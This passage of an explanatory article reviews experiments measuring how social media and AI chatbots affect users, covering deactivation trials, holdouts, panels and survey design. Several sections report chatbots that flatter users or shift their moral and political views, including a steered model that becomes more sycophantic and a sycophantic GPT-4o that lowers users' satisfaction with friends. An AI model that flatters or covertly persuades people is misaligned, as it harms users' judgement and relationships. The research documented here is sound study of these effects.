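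The other dispute concerns E, because Meta changed its normal feed during the study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that the study did not report 63 temporary "break-glass" changes, which Meta designed to make unreliable news less visible after the election. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using a separate Facebook dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by around 24% in a period overlapping the experiment. They conclude that the temporary changes may account for a considerable part of the gap between the two feeds.

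The two figures are not directly comparable because Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, while the original study classified posts by who had posted them, and the emergency period does not exactly match the experiment's. In the original paper, Guess and colleagues cautioned that their results might have differed if they had compared the normal feed with another ranking system instead of a chronological feed. That caveat does not cover a change in the normal feed itself.

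The criticism is strong on exposure to misinformation but weaker on the null result for attitudes, because the study still assigned users to feeds at random. The null result holds for the ranking Meta used that autumn, but it may not hold for the ranking used before or afterwards.

As in Twitter's holdout, ranking could also indirectly affect people on the chronological feed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that the study could not capture how ranking changes what people post.

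### Paying people to leave social media

Deactivating an account removes more than switching off a ranking algorithm does, because the user loses access to the accounts they follow. Deactivation also lets researchers study how a whole platform affects wellbeing.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) report the largest such experiment in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. In partnership with Meta, they recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 election. They offered $150 to a randomly chosen 27% to stay off the platform for six weeks, and $25 to the rest to stay off for only the first week. At the end, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

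Six weeks away from Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 SD compared with one week away. For Instagram, the index improved by 0.041 SD, which was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. These effects are small. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, they are equivalent to about 4% of people moving one step on a five-step scale, such as from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". In an exploratory analysis, the Instagram effect was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 SD.

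Among the participants whose phone use was tracked, leaving Facebook cut time on it by 37 minutes a day but total time on phone apps by only about 9. Leaving Instagram cut time on it by 20 minutes a day and did not significantly change the total. The experiment therefore mostly compares Facebook or Instagram with other apps, and it can't detect an effect that all these apps share.

Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the experiment. Allcott and colleagues weighted the sample to resemble the platforms' users, but it still excludes people who would not leave for $25 a week, and the platform may have changed those people most.

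#### A comparison with students who did not have Facebook yet

For Facebook, a comparison with people who had not yet been exposed does exist. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined the opening dates for 775 colleges with a national survey of student health. They compared the change in mental health at colleges that got Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that were still waiting:

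effect = (after − before, at colleges that got it) − (after − before, at colleges still waiting)

The subtraction removes both fixed differences between colleges and the effects of events that affected students everywhere. Facebook chose the order of the colleges rather than drawing it by lottery, so the method has to assume that, without Facebook, mental health would have followed parallel trends at both sets of colleges. Braghieri and colleagues also compared students at the same college who had different lengths of access to Facebook, which does not require that assumption.

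Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 SD, and the effect grew with exposure over the two and a half years studied. The worsening is equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%.

Subtracting the removal estimate of 0.060 from the rollout estimate of 0.085 does not give a reliable value for R − N. The rollout study covers students, while the removal experiment covers adults of all ages. Facebook in 2005 was also a different product, which had no newsfeed at first. It reached a whole college at once, so the rollout estimate includes the effect of everyone else's use, while a person who deactivates alone still lives among Facebook users. The fact that both estimates point in the same direction is more informative than the gap between them, because the two studies have different weaknesses.

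### Paying people to give up AI assistants

Zhao and colleagues adapted the design for AI assistants between May and July 2026. The group that gave up assistants for 14 days received $80, and the one-day group received $5.71. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services in Chrome and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. The researchers had to rely on participants' own reports for other assistants used on a phone. Of the 14-day participants who finished, 81% complied fully.

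Two weeks after everyone was free to use AI again, the groups differed in loneliness by 0.16 SD (p = 0.016), compared with 0.10 SD during the trial. Emotional state and broader psychological wellbeing still did not differ significantly. At the follow-up, the 14-day group also reported feeling more competent and more autonomous, by 0.18 SD each, although neither difference had been significant when the trial ended.

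The larger figure at follow-up does not show that the effect grew. The two estimates come from different statistical models, both are imprecise, and fewer people answered the later survey (76% of the original 14-day group and 66% of the one-day group). If people who had enjoyed their two weeks without AI were more likely to respond, the difference between the groups would look larger than it was.

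If the lasting gap between the groups is real, the longer break had effects that continued after it ended. People may have kept up social habits they formed during the break. They may also have gone on using AI less. The 14-day group said they did, but the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference in use between the groups. Either way, the follow-up compares users who had a long break with users who had a short one. It does not estimate R − N, because everyone in the study had used an assistant before.

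Two other findings suggest that the trial was too short to show the whole effect. The difference between the groups in daily social contact was still widening when the two weeks ended, as it would if people recover gradually. Loneliness also fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, whereas the time they usually spent on it each day made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that assistants become more embedded in people's routines over the years, which would fit an influence that builds up slowly. But the trial did not randomize account age, so early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

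The sample also leaves out people who depend heavily on AI. The researchers screened 7,900 ChatGPT users and invited the 1,250 who met their criteria, which included being willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

### What participants know about their assignment

A company can run a holdout without telling anyone which group they are in, but people paid to give something up know they have done so. Braghieri and colleagues list three ways this can distort the results. Participants may give the answers they think the researchers want, behave differently because someone is watching them, or feel happier because of the money.

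Giving the comparison group a short break is a partial remedy. Allcott and colleagues did this so that everyone would feel part of a deactivation study and the groups would be less likely to drop out at different rates. But people still know whether they signed up for a long break or a short one, and the payments still differ.

Participants who know their assignment may give the answers they think researchers want, but this risk depends on the outcome. A participant on X who learns that she has been given the algorithmic feed has no obvious reason to report a lower opinion of President Zelensky. Those who switched to the chronological feed also knew their assignment, and their answers barely changed. The risk is greater for loneliness. Someone who gives up AI for two weeks and reports every day how many people she has talked to can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. However,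 Zhao and colleagues found no effect on emotional state, and a general wish to please would probably have improved those answers too.

### Finding people who have never had an assistant

As Zhao and colleagues note, experiments that introduce people to AI become harder to run as the number of non-users shrinks. The remaining non-users are also increasingly unusual, so their reactions may be a poor guide to everyone else's. Trials that vary a chatbot's behaviour do not solve this, because every participant gets a chatbot.

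A company that supplies an assistant to schools could randomly delay its launch, drawing lots so that some schools receive it a year before others. This would resemble Facebook's spread through the colleges, except that a lottery would make the early and late schools alike on average. Assigning whole schools would also capture effects that pass between friends. But the comparison would end when the last school received the assistant. Students at the waiting schools could also still use ChatGPT at home, in which case the experiment would measure what the school's assistant adds to the AI they already have.

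A company can more easily create a never-exposed group for a new feature than for a whole assistant. If it sets up a holdout just before it launches memory, which lets an assistant draw on earlier conversations, people in the holdout may have used the assistant, but not with memory. If memory makes people confide in the assistant and stop confiding in their friends, comparing the holdout with users who have memory can show it, provided that people in the holdout don't get the same feature from a competitor.

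New users are a third source, but they may already have used other assistants, so a company that assigns them to groups at sign-up should first ask which ones. The company also cannot easily withhold the assistant altogether from people who have just asked for it, since most would go to a rival.

A company could also measure N, E and R in the same experiment. When it launches memory, it could withhold the feature from one random group, give it to a second permanently, and give it to a third for a year before taking it away. Comparing the third group with the first would estimate R − N directly, which none of the experiments on X, Facebook or ChatGPT could do. People who lose the feature will notice and may be annoyed for a while, so the company would need to survey all three groups several times after the removal to distinguish temporary annoyance from a lasting change.

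## Measuring beliefs, preferences and wellbeing repeatedly

Researchers have to ask the same people the same questions more than once to tell temporary annoyance from a lasting change. In a panel within a randomised experiment, they survey everyone before it begins (the baseline), at intervals while one group uses the system (the waves), and some time after that group stops using it (the follow-up).

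*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) uses a simple schedule of three measurements. Its 124 participants first judged a set of moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, each discussed the dilemmas with one of two chatbots programmed with different moral outlooks, then judged the dilemmas again. The final measurement came two weeks later.

The baseline has to be measured before exposure begins, which is easy to get wrong with questions about AI itself. Fang and colleagues tested whether using ChatGPT for a month made people emotionally dependent on it, but they first measured dependence after a week of use, so their baseline includes any dependence that developed during that week.

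### Comparing changes instead of final answers

A baseline lets researchers compare how much each group changed, and not just where each group ended up. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report a case where this matters a lot. They analysed the same 981 people as Fang and colleagues, who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after, participants said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues:

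| Assigned topics | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 points |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 points |
| Difference | 11.4 points | 24.2 points | **12.8 points** |

The difference-in-differences estimate, which subtracts one group's change from the other's, is that personal conversations raised the preference for AI by 12.8 points. Using only the final survey would give 24.2 points, but nearly half of that gap existed before anyone had talked to the chatbot.

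The study of Facebook's spread through American colleges used the same subtraction, which required assuming parallel trends. Random assignment makes that assumption reasonable here.

However, with roughly 330 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a starting gap as large as 11.4 points. The researchers analysed only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. They excluded many for using the chatbot too little, and the assigned topic may have influenced how much people used it.

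Difference-in-differences also assumes that the whole starting gap would have lasted. If some people in the personal group just happened to feel keen on AI on the day of the first survey, part of the gap would have closed by itself. Researchers can allow for this by estimating how well the first answers predict the last ones:

effect = 24.2 − b × 11.4

When b is 1, the starting gap persists in full and the formula gives 12.8 points again. If b were 0.6, the effect would be 17.4 points. Most of the chatbot trials estimate something like b from their data instead of assuming it is 1. Shi and colleagues did so with a logistic regression, in which personal topics tripled the odds of choosing AI.

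### Effects that fade, build up or arrive late

A survey taken right after a conversation with an AI can greatly overestimate the conversation's lasting effect on attitudes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with an AI moved people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points immediately afterwards. When 2,782 participants rated their attitudes again 5 to 10 months later, 1.9 points of the AI's effect remained (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4.

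Changes in feelings can fade faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats talked to a chatbot for five minutes, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or about cats and dogs. The political chat made them warmer towards Republicans by 0.46 SD, but only about 0.15 SD of that remained a week later.

Researchers can't predict the effect of regular use from how quickly the effect of one conversation fades alone. Suppose someone had such a conversation every week, each added 0.46 SD, and a third of the total effect always remained by the next. The effect just after a conversation would level off at 0.46 / (1 − 1/3) = 0.69 SD. But each conversation might add less if people tired of them. To find out, researchers have to expose people repeatedly and measure them as they go.

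Other effects arrive late, as the differences in competence and autonomy did in the deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues.

Repeated measurements can show that people changed without showing why. Participants in *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, felt closer to the model and told it more about themselves as the sessions went on. Several of the changes over time were about the same in every experimental group, with or without personalisation, so personalisation can't explain them. They could still be an effect of talking to a chatbot, or people could have become more relaxed about the study. Only a group without a chatbot could separate these explanations.

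### What to ask

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) surveys existing questionnaires that suit research on AI. Some measure loneliness, while others measure how much contact someone has with family and friends. Fang and colleagues used both kinds, since a person can feel lonely in company or content when alone. Some wellbeing scales cover pleasure and satisfaction, while others cover purpose and personal growth. If an assistant writes all of a hobbyist's code, he might be satisfied but stop learning, and a study that measured only satisfaction would miss that he had stopped.

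Survey scales often overlap. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked participants 23 questions on depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connectedness. Because the answers were closely related, the researchers combined them into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. They set each question's weight from the baseline answers and used the same weights before and after.

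Beliefs and values need their own questions, such as how immoral an act is on a nine-point scale or how sure the respondent is that AI systems are conscious.

Real choices are a useful check on self-reports because they require people to give up something, such as time or money. At the end of their trial, Kirk and colleagues let participants say goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra time. About 44% did, and they had reported much more sadness about the conversations ending than the others (65.6 against 35.9 on a 100-point scale). *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* included decisions about donating to charity. About four and a half months after the conversations, the researchers detected no effect of either the AI or professional canvassers on a new donation decision.

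Researchers can also ask a few short questions every day, so people don't have to remember how they felt over the past month. Kirk and colleagues asked about mood just before and after each conversation.

A cheaper option is to estimate people's states from what they type to the chatbot. Mitchell and colleagues warn that, without proper validation, such estimates are only weak approximations. The estimates also can't be used to compare users with a holdout group that has no chatbot, because that group has no conversations to analyse.

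Researchers should keep the wording of their questions the same from one survey to the next. In their first survey of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues asked each person for their main reason for using the chatbots. A year later they asked people to rate four reasons separately, because many had more than one. The new question was better, but it made the two surveys harder to compare.

### A month with a chatbot that acts like a friend

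Kirk and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how people's reactions to a chatbot change with repeated use. They studied what they call relationship-seeking behaviour, in which a chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences and shares more about "itself" over time.

They controlled this behaviour from inside the model. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained one more list, called a steering vector, which makes the replies warmer and more personal when added to those numbers, and colder and more formal when subtracted:

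h′ = h + λv

Here h stands for the model's numbers at one stage of its processing, v is the vector and λ is the dose. Each participant got one of five variants of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

The researchers controlled the model's warmth with a steering vector instead of simpler written instructions, because participants can talk a chatbot out of its instructions. When the researchers simulated users who asked for a different style, models with written instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models shifted by less than 0.25. However, the vector also made the model more sycophantic. In tests over a slightly wider range of doses, its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting to 88.6% at the warmest, so flattery may explain some of the results.

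The trial began with 2,028 British adults, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation. They talked to their chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or British policy, and to use a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

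#### Liking fell while attachment grew

After the first conversation, people rated the warm variants 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm variants had fallen by 0.17 points per conversation, and ratings of the cold ones had risen by 0.19. If both trends had continued at the same rates, the difference would have disappeared after about 11 more conversations. People never found the warm variants significantly more helpful.

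Attachment, by contrast, increased. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Sadness was 6 points higher on average with the warm variants. It rose by 1.9 points a week across all variants, and somewhat faster with the warm ones. Meanwhile, participants felt less understood by the chatbot over time. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern familiar from addiction research.

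The evidence for growing attachment is weaker than the evidence for declining appeal. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot altogether, so some of the rise may be ordinary sadness at something ending. The faster rise with warm variants was only just significant (p = 0.045).

The researchers also sorted participants into four profiles based on their ratings over the month. About 23% liked the chatbot less over time but became sadder about the conversations ending. Because everyone was assigned a profile, random variation alone would have put some people in this one. Comparing the variants is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warm variant instead of a cold one, about one more fitted this profile.

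The month of warm conversations did not measurably improve wellbeing. Emotional health differed by 0.00 SD between the warm and cold variants (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and social health differed by 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small differences, at least for conversations of 5 to 10 minutes a day.

#### Why one satisfaction rating would mislead

If a company had asked people to rate the chatbot only once, after their first conversation, it would have chosen a warm variant. It would also have overestimated, by a factor of nearly three, how much more engaging people would find that variant a month later.

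It would also have encouraged people to talk about their feelings. After the first conversation, participants assigned to personal topics rated the chatbot 2.6 points more engaging and 3.9 points more likeable than those assigned to policy topics did. Over the whole month, they rated it no more engaging and 4.3 points less helpful, and they ended with slightly worse emotional health (−0.06 SD, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to −0.01).

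Moving the rating to the last day would not solve the problem. The warm variants still rated 4 points higher that day, and a rating of how engaging a chatbot is does not show that people have become attached to it or that their wellbeing has not improved. Most participants (93%) said they had enjoyed the study.

The trial with one conversation shows which effects needed repetition. After a month of daily use, people with warm variants were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than people with cold ones, and 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. A month after a single conversation, the differences were 1.3 and 0.9 points, and neither was significant. Each trial randomly assigned people to warm or cold variants, so all four differences estimate causal effects. However, people were not randomly assigned between the trials, so Kirk and colleagues cannot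 say for certain that repetition explains why people were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one conversation.

### What the other trials compared

Everyone in both of these trials talked to a chatbot, so the wellbeing results show that warm and cold chatbots had similar effects, but not whether those effects were good or bad. A trial can only measure an effect relative to what its comparison group did.

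#### Voice and topics

Fang and colleagues also gave everyone a chatbot. They randomly assigned their 981 participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and separately to the three kinds of topic. Text and freely chosen topics were the controls. After four weeks, people who had used either voice were slightly less lonely than people who had used text. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, the coefficients were −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the expressive one. People assigned to personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own (a coefficient of 0.03).

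These estimates hold daily use constant, which partly undoes the random assignment. Whether people were assigned voice or text affected how long they used the chatbot, with averages of 6.2 minutes a day for the expressive voice and 4.4 for text. Comparing people who used it for six minutes a day therefore means comparing typical users of the expressive voice with unusually keen text users, who could differ in loneliness for reasons unrelated to voice. The finding that heavier users were lonelier is correlational, since nobody assigned people to heavy use.

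#### Flattery, with a group that had no AI

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,400 American adults for three weeks and analysed data from 1,364. Participants in three groups each had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with GPT-4o, which the researchers had set up to affirm the user's views in one group, stay neutral in another and challenge the user's views in the third. A fourth group had no conversations with the AI.

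In the main comparison, people who used the sycophantic chatbot became more inclined than those who used the neutral one to take personal problems to the AI, relative to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with other people.

The group without AI completed only the first and last surveys, so it can't show how the weekly outcomes would have changed without a chatbot. Its members also didn't spend 12 sessions thinking about their problems. If the chatbot groups had ended up happier or sadder than this group, the cause could have been the AI, the time spent reflecting or the extra surveys. A better design would give the group without AI every survey and have its members write about the same dilemmas in a diary.

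#### When the system changes how people read the scale

Lower satisfaction with friends can mean that time with friends has got worse, or that people now expect more of it. Researchers call it response shift when people's answers change because they interpret the question or use the scale differently. Write S for how good someone's social life is and c for the standard they judge it by, and suppose that their reported satisfaction is roughly S − c. The difference between the groups is then

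(difference in S) − (difference in c)

and the survey reveals only the total. Random assignment does not help, because the chatbot may have changed the standards of one group and not the other.

The sycophancy trial probably comes closest to an example among these studies, though Ibrahim and colleagues don't use the term. They suggest that effortless understanding from an AI makes people expect more from human relationships. People in the sycophantic group felt about as understood by others as people in the neutral group did. But they felt only 0.13 points better understood by people than by the AI, compared with 0.56 points in the neutral group, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the fall in satisfaction.

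If the standard did rise, the harm may still be real, since someone who has come to find her friends disappointing is worse off. But her disappointment doesn't show that her friends have become less kind. Response shift can also hide a loss. A man who sees his friends half as often may come to expect less company and report the same satisfaction as before.

Researchers can check for this by asking both groups to rate the same short description of a fictional friendship. If the chatbot group rates it lower, that group's standard has probably changed. Researchers can also ask about things people can count, such as how many friends they saw that week.

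#### A human partner as the comparison

Shi and colleagues report two experiments before presenting their 28-day data. People chose whether to share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and the researchers then randomly assigned them one or the other for five minutes. Of the people assigned the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those assigned a human.

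It is tempting to conclude that five minutes with an AI wins people over. But the number of people in each group who had chosen an AI at the start suggests otherwise:

| Partner | Chose AI before | Would choose AI next time | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% | +2.4 points |
| Human stranger | 62.2% | 45.5% | −16.7 points |

Most of the difference comes from people who talked to a stranger and then became more willing to do it again. They had found the stranger less judgmental than they expected. The changes are only approximate because the later question was about a future conversation rather than the one they had just had. A group that talked to nobody would have shown how much of each change came from the conversation.

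#### Each person as their own control

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, used each participant as their own control. On a nine-point scale, 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then tried to change their judgment of four of the acts, while for four others a chatbot talked about something else. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the acts again.

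When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and it was 6.81 at the follow-up. When it argued for strictness, as it did with only 26 of those who returned, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67. Ratings of the acts in the control conversations hardly changed. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks, but the changes between the end of the conversations and the follow-up were not significant, so the safer conclusion is that the effect lasted.

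The way the chatbot chose which direction to argue is also a problem. It argued for leniency when a rating was above five and for strictness when it was below. Very high and very low answers tend to move towards the middle when the question is asked again, because some of them were extreme by chance. This regression to the mean would produce changes in the same directions as persuasion. The control ratings averaged about 5.5, so there was little room for the effect to appear in them. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this explanation, but choosing the direction at random would have avoided the problem.

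#### What each comparison can establish

| Trial | Comparison | What it can establish | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Colder variants of the same model | The effect of a warm manner | The effect of having a chatbot |
| Fang and colleagues | Text and freely chosen topics | The effect of voice or topic | The effect of having a chatbot |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, neutral group | A chatbot that takes no side | The effect of affirmation | Any effect that both chatbots share |
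| Ibrahim and colleagues, group without AI | No conversations and fewer surveys | The combined effect of the chatbot, the reflection and the surveys | Which of these was responsible |
| Shi and colleagues, short experiments | A human stranger | Whether an AI partner leaves people keener on AI than a human partner does | Which of the two partners changed their minds |
| Teng and colleagues | Other acts rated by the same person | The effect of persuasion on the acts discussed | Any change that spreads to all of a person's judgments |

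The comparison with the group that uses no AI matters most for finding influence through channels nobody has listed, because every other group is exposed to whatever the chatbots have in common.

### A panel without random assignment

The trials lasted three or four weeks at most. Zhang and colleagues' panel of Character.AI users covered about a year, but nobody assigned the users to use the service or to stop. The study can therefore show how their use and wellbeing changed over time, but not whether the chatbots caused any change in wellbeing.

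Adjusting for how people felt in the first survey removes one explanation, that unhappy people use chatbots more and stay unhappy. It doesn't account for events between the surveys, such as a break-up, that make someone both lonelier and more eager to talk to a chatbot.

The order of events is also less clear than the year between the surveys suggests. Heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later, once Zhang and colleagues accounted for initial wellbeing and later use (−0.03, p = 0.51). The link they found was between use and wellbeing in the second survey, which was also the only one to measure time spent with other people. Low wellbeing may therefore have led people to use chatbots more and see others less, instead of the reverse. To test how much the timing mattered, they simulated levels of use between the two surveys. The association stayed negative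 throughout but weakened as they gave more weight to use at the start.

Average agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" fell from 4.99 to 4.41 out of 7, but part of the apparent decline comes from a change in who answered. The first figure is for all 1,182 people, and the second is for the 439 who returned. People with lower wellbeing at the start were more likely to return, and 51.9% of those who returned were single, compared with 40.6% of the original group. Comparing the same 439 people at both dates would remove this problem, but it would still not show what their year would have been like without Character.AI.

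## Asking users whether they approve of how they were affected

A panel can show that a system changed people, but not whether they mind. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, a flattering chatbot left people more inclined to take their personal problems to an AI. Some of them may be glad of this and others may regret it, so researchers have to ask them whether they approve.

People can approve of an item, the time they spent, or a change in themselves, and these judgements can differ. A man who has watched woodworking videos every evening for a year might think nearly all of them were good, regret staying up until two in the morning, and be glad he learned to build a table. His sister might have enjoyed her videos and not regret the evenings, but dislike how impatient she has become with books. Judgements about changes in oneself bear most directly on influence, but platforms seem to ask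 for them less often than the other two.

### What platforms ask

Facebook has asked users about individual posts for at least ten years. *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* (Zhang and Chen, 2016) describes a survey of tens of thousands of people a day, who gave each story one to five stars for "how much did you want to see this story". In 2019 Facebook began asking "Is this post worth your time?", and it moves similar posts up or down the feed according to the answers (Gupta, *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, 2021). For Reels, Facebook's short videos, the question is "To what extent does this video match your interests?" (Meta, *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback*, 2026).

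YouTube asks viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and then asks why, for example whether it was inspirational or meaningful. It counts the time spent watching as "valued watchtime" only if the rating is four or five. YouTube also asks about whole visits. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a survey in which viewers could report too many clickbait videos on their homepage that day, or too few new topics. According to Search Engine Journal, YouTube's Beaupré says the aim is to learn how viewers "feel about the time they're spending".

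The wording of a question strongly affects the answers. Staff from seven platforms attended the workshop behind the report by Cunningham and colleagues, and several had found that people answer "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" differently. "Worth your time" turned out to be an easy standard to meet. On five-point scales most people choose four or five, so YouTube once offered a scale that ran from "not good" through three kinds of good to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also choose a question because of the answers it produces. Former employees have claimed that Facebook chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

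Companies also ask users about bad experiences. Meta's TRIPS survey measured what share of Facebook and Instagram users had come across bullying, nudity, misinformation and other problems in the previous seven days. Users can report harm that automatic filters miss, since whether a remark is bullying may depend on who made it and to whom. These reports can also serve as outcomes in a holdout. In 2020 Instagram compared its users with a holdout group and found that recent product changes had reduced the severity of the bullying that people reported, but not how common it was.

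Regret about using a platform is closer to a judgement about how the time was spent. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) treats widespread regret, or a sense of lost self-control, as a sign that a platform is failing its users. It proposes outside surveys of regret as a check on companies, which can be run without a platform's permission. The Neely Center at the University of Southern California tracks Americans' experiences on different platforms through its Neely Social Media Index. Cunningham and colleagues report that the center has replicated some of the companies' internal findings, including some on bad experiences with political content. Outside surveys can also include people who have quit, whom in-app pop-ups miss. But the organisers can't assign people to platforms, so differences in regret between platforms may only reflect who uses them.

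All these questions concern posts, videos, visits or weeks. To learn whether people approve of a change in themselves, a company would have to tell them what the change is. For example, it could tell a user that she now takes most of her problems to an assistant instead of to her family, and ask whether she is glad.

### How a few answers become predictions for everyone

Few users see these surveys, and even fewer answer them. The Chinese video platform Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and people click on fewer than 2% of those questionnaires, so it gets less than one answer for every 10,000 views (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*).

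To use the answers in ranking, companies predict what everyone else would have said. Meta first shows its question in a random sample of viewing sessions and weights the answers to correct for who saw it and who replied. It reduces the five-point answers to two categories, roughly satisfied and not satisfied. It then trains a small model to predict the category from numbers that its main ranking model already produces, such as the chance that this user will like or share this video, together with information about the video and the user's past behaviour. The predicted probability becomes one more term in the formula that ranks the videos. In simplified form:

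score = w₁ p(like) + w₂ p(share) + … + wₛ p(satisfied)

Each p is a predicted probability, and each w is a weight that the company chooses.

The predictions are useful but rough. Meta's new model correctly predicts whether a video matches someone's interests 71.5% of the time, up from 59.5% for its earlier rules of thumb. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they accounted for only about 4% of the variation (0.2² = 0.04). YouTube follows good practice by checking its model against real answers that it keeps out of the training data. But those answers come from people who respond to surveys, so the check can't detect errors in predictions about people who never respond.

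Predicted survey answers are poor at detecting influence because they are based largely on behaviour. Suppose a year of recommendations has given a woman a habit of watching prank videos, and she wants to stop. She still watches them to the end and clicks "like" on a few, as contented fans do, so the model predicts that she is satisfied, and only her own answer could show that she isn't.

Facebook has also predicted users' answers about harm to others. According to a New York Times report that Gruber (2020) quotes, the company found that users were more likely to call a post "bad for the world" if it had reached many people. Its engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would describe this way and moved those posts down the feed. Objectionable posts became less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. SFist's *Facebook Grapples With How Misinformation and Hate Speech Are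 Very Profitable* (2020) reports that an internal memo called the results "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". According to Gizmodo, Facebook adopted a weaker version that had less effect on sessions.

What people say they want from AI assistants in general seems to reveal little about which responses they will prefer. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a model that pooled everyone's ratings put pairs of responses in the right order 65.8% of the time. Adding each person's stated priorities did not detectably improve accuracy. Adding the person's feedback on responses in other conversations raised it by 0.13 points, which may be due to chance, since this was one of 12 such comparisons. People may be bad at describing their priorities, or they may reward responses that they would not endorse on reflection.

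### What people engage with and what they say they want

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people tweets they approved of. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter (yes, indifferent or no).

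The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between the algorithm's tweets and the newest ones. Milli and colleagues asked about partisanship, hostility and the two political sides only for political tweets.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's opponents | | +0.24 |
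| Reader's feelings about the other side | | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

In raw figures, 62% of the political tweets that the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological list. The algorithm also showed a larger share of tweets from political opponents, at 16% of its political tweets compared with 11% of the chronological ones.

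Users only slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, and they preferred a plain list for politics. Yet Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm, so time spent was a poor guide to approval. In an interview with Hendrix (2024) in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee, describes this as a gap between what people want and what they "want to want".

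Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranks by approval. They sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. This feed had less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's, and made readers happier.

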